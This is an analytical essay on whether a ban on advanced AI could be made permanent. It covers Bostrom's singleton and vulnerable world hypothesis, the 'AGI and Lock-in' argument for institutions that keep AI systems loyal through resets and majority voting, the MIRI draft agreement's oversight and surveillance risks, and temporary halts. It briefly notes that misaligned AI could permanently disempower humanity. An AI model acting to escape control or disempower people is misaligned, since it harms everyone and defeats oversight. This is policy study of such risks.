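Treaties fail partly because no authority above the states can stop a state from leaving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with such an authority a "singleton". *What is lock in* describes it as a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government, and its members might be able to keep their own laws on most subjects.

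A singleton that banned a capability would have no outside rival to race against, and no member could lawfully withdraw. It would still face rebellions, coups and changes of mind. The physicist Jess Riedel, cited in *What is lock in*, adds a second condition for permanence, that the singleton's values stay the same over time. Human governments have never met that condition for long.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want such an authority anyway. The hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited power to solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

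Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a thought experiment in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Once the recipe was known, it would be too late for governments to ban nuclear physics. They could try to eliminate glass, metal or sources of electricity, but that would end modern life.

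The Next Web (2019) lists the four ways Bostrom considers for making a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change the range of people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He thinks general protection requires both of the last two. Global governance alone could restrain states, but not a person able to build a weapon from a battery and a piece of glass.

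The policing would have to be extraordinarily good. Suppose a million people could each build such a bomb, and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. On average, one person a year would try. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a successful one is still about 1% a year, which gives a ban a 37% chance of lasting a century.

This is an argument that the world may need a permanent ban, but it gives little reason to think that anyone could maintain one. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he says that the case for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is strong roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability. He also discusses the dangers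 of both.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and stresses the harm that relying too much on governance could do. Less drastic measures might also lower the risk, such as working out which combinations of capabilities are dangerous, or studying the few people who would want to use them for mass destruction.

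### Whether AI could make a ban permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove the main reasons institutions change. They assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution with such AGI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

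An institution would first have to preserve its aims. People reinterpret written charters, but an institution could store a complete AI mind and ask it how the original aims apply to a new situation. Error-correcting codes would keep the stored copy exact, and duplicates in many places would protect it from local disasters.

It would then need staff who stayed loyal to those aims. Human officials have their own ambitions and eventually retire, whereas an institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a version it had tested. It could also have several AI systems vote on important decisions. If each of eleven systems had a 10% chance of having drifted, and they drifted independently, the chance that most of them had drifted would be about 0.03%. Voting helps much less if all eleven share a flaw and drift in the same direction.

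Finally, the institution would have to stop others from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, with loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else. It could watch all potential rivals and prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power. Their best guess is that only an alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable resources would end it.

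This is still less than for ever, but far longer than any treaty has lasted. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an average yearly risk of failure of about one in ten million. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build it. They also assume that researchers will learn to make AI reliably pursue the intended aims, which nobody can yet do. If researchers fail and developers keep building more capable systems anyway, AI could permanently disempower humanity.

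An authority using this method to ban advanced AI would have to build it first. AGI in this sense could by definition automate AI research, which the MIRI agreement is meant to prevent. The authority could exempt itself, but then the capability would still exist on its computers, where somebody could steal or misuse it.

Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability, as might other technologies, so an authority could perhaps enforce a ban on superintelligence with weaker systems. It could also start with an ordinary treaty and switch to AI enforcement once researchers had made the AI safe. But the treaty would have to last until then without the help of AGI, and it would face all the usual risks of treaties.

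Extreme stability would also preserve mistakes. If the founders defined the forbidden capability badly, or banned something that later turned out to be safe and valuable, it might be impossible to correct the error. A very cautious institution might even stop research in philosophy to keep its AI systems from changing their values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* warns that rapid progress in AI could introduce, in quick succession, many new ways of making power last, which would leave little time to choose what they preserve.

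### Who controls the authority

A lasting authority would need great power over AI. If its own staff or leading members could use that power to break the ban, preventing outsiders from breaking it would guarantee little.

Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would hold reports of forbidden methods as well as copies of models. Each country would set up secure channels for scientists who discovered such a method by accident, and would share their reports with the Technical Body's research division. The reports would help the Technical Body know what to look for, but the division would gradually build up the world's best collection of dangerous methods, and anyone who stole it could skip years of research.

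The two founders, the United States and China, would have more influence than any other member. The Technical Body must give them everything it learns about compliance, unfiltered. Since either founder can veto a challenge inspection of its own sites, other members would depend on each founder to watch the other. That protects them if one founder cheats, but the two could still agree, as the only members of the Council, to relax the rules for their own military projects and keep them for everyone else.

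A single state might also take control of the system, for example if the other founder collapsed or became dependent on it. That state would then have the collected information, influence over the supply of chips, and an accepted legal reason to attack anyone who built a competing system.

#### Surveillance and repression

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the power to control AI infrastructure centrally, monitor training runs and track researchers. Their draft allows inspectors to interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor where people who once did restricted research now work. An authoritarian government could use this information to punish scientists who criticised it.

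If better methods made it possible to build a dangerous system with fewer chips and less skill, the authority would also have to watch more people to keep the risk from rising. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. They say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and that monitoring them would certainly not be morally desirable, even if it were possible. They want to ban research partly to avoid this.

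They also argue that continuing on the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they think perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would leave time to create institutions that could hold such people to account. This reply is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off than to someone who expects it soon, because the authority's powers would exist from the start.

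To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest control by several governments, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their draft adds confidentiality rules, and a researcher's home government may oversee interviews. These safeguards have costs and gaps:

- Control by several governments makes it harder for one to abuse the system, but also slows decisions.
- Narrow powers protect citizens until a new technique falls outside them, and then the authority will want wider ones.
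- The authority can't be fully transparent about research it is trying to keep secret.
- A home government that sits in on an interview can protect the researcher, or frighten them into silence.

The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations of the agreement or activities that seriously risk human extinction, but it might not protect an official who revealed that a government was using chip inspections to spy on its opponents. Courts or an independent inspector could review such complaints, but the authority would have little way to make that review effective in a country without independent courts.

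### Halting until development is safe

A temporary halt requires much less of its institutions, because it only has to last until its purpose is complete, so the yearly risk of failure does not have to keep falling for ever. If that risk is 1%, the halt has a 95% chance of lasting five years and an 82% chance of lasting twenty. At 4%, the rate for the three treaties that ended, the chances are 82% and 44%.

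MIRI's agreement has no end date, though Scher and colleagues intend the halt to be temporary. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last much longer because nobody knows how long the research will take. After the agreement takes effect, their plan has one stage for solving the problems that led to the halt and another for introducing superintelligence safely.

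Some critics object that this plan has no workable exit. They prefer a "controlled takeoff", in which governments slow AI development and let it continue in steps as evidence of safety accumulates. They argue that researchers need capable models both to study alignment and to help with the work, so a halt would delay the discoveries that are supposed to end it. Meanwhile, the agreement might collapse, as this kind of regime often did in war games that some of these critics ran. Development could then resume in a hurry and without the missing safety research.

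Defenders of the halt reply that the authority could approve projects individually once developers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Researchers who needed a large training run for a safety experiment could apply for permission, and independent experts could check the need. Officials decades from now would also know more about AI than anyone drafting exit rules today. On this view, the two plans differ mainly in whether work stops or continues while the evidence is incomplete.

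Scher and colleagues are also wary of relying on more capable AI to solve alignment. Early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly. A more capable system would be more likely to solve it, but also more dangerous if it had the wrong aims. Both sides therefore have to estimate how capable an AI can become before people lose control of it, and no experiment has settled that.

The defenders' reply shows that the authority could end the halt, but not that the evidence for a safety case would ever appear if nobody could build the systems. The authority would also have to choose which mistake to risk more. Approving a system too early might have irreversible results. If the authority demanded near certainty, a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, and people would lose whatever benefits safe systems might have brought.

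Scher and colleagues expect somebody to develop superintelligence eventually and want the halt to make that outcome beneficial. States that signed their agreement would be accepting a delay, after which someone would develop the forbidden capability under supervision.
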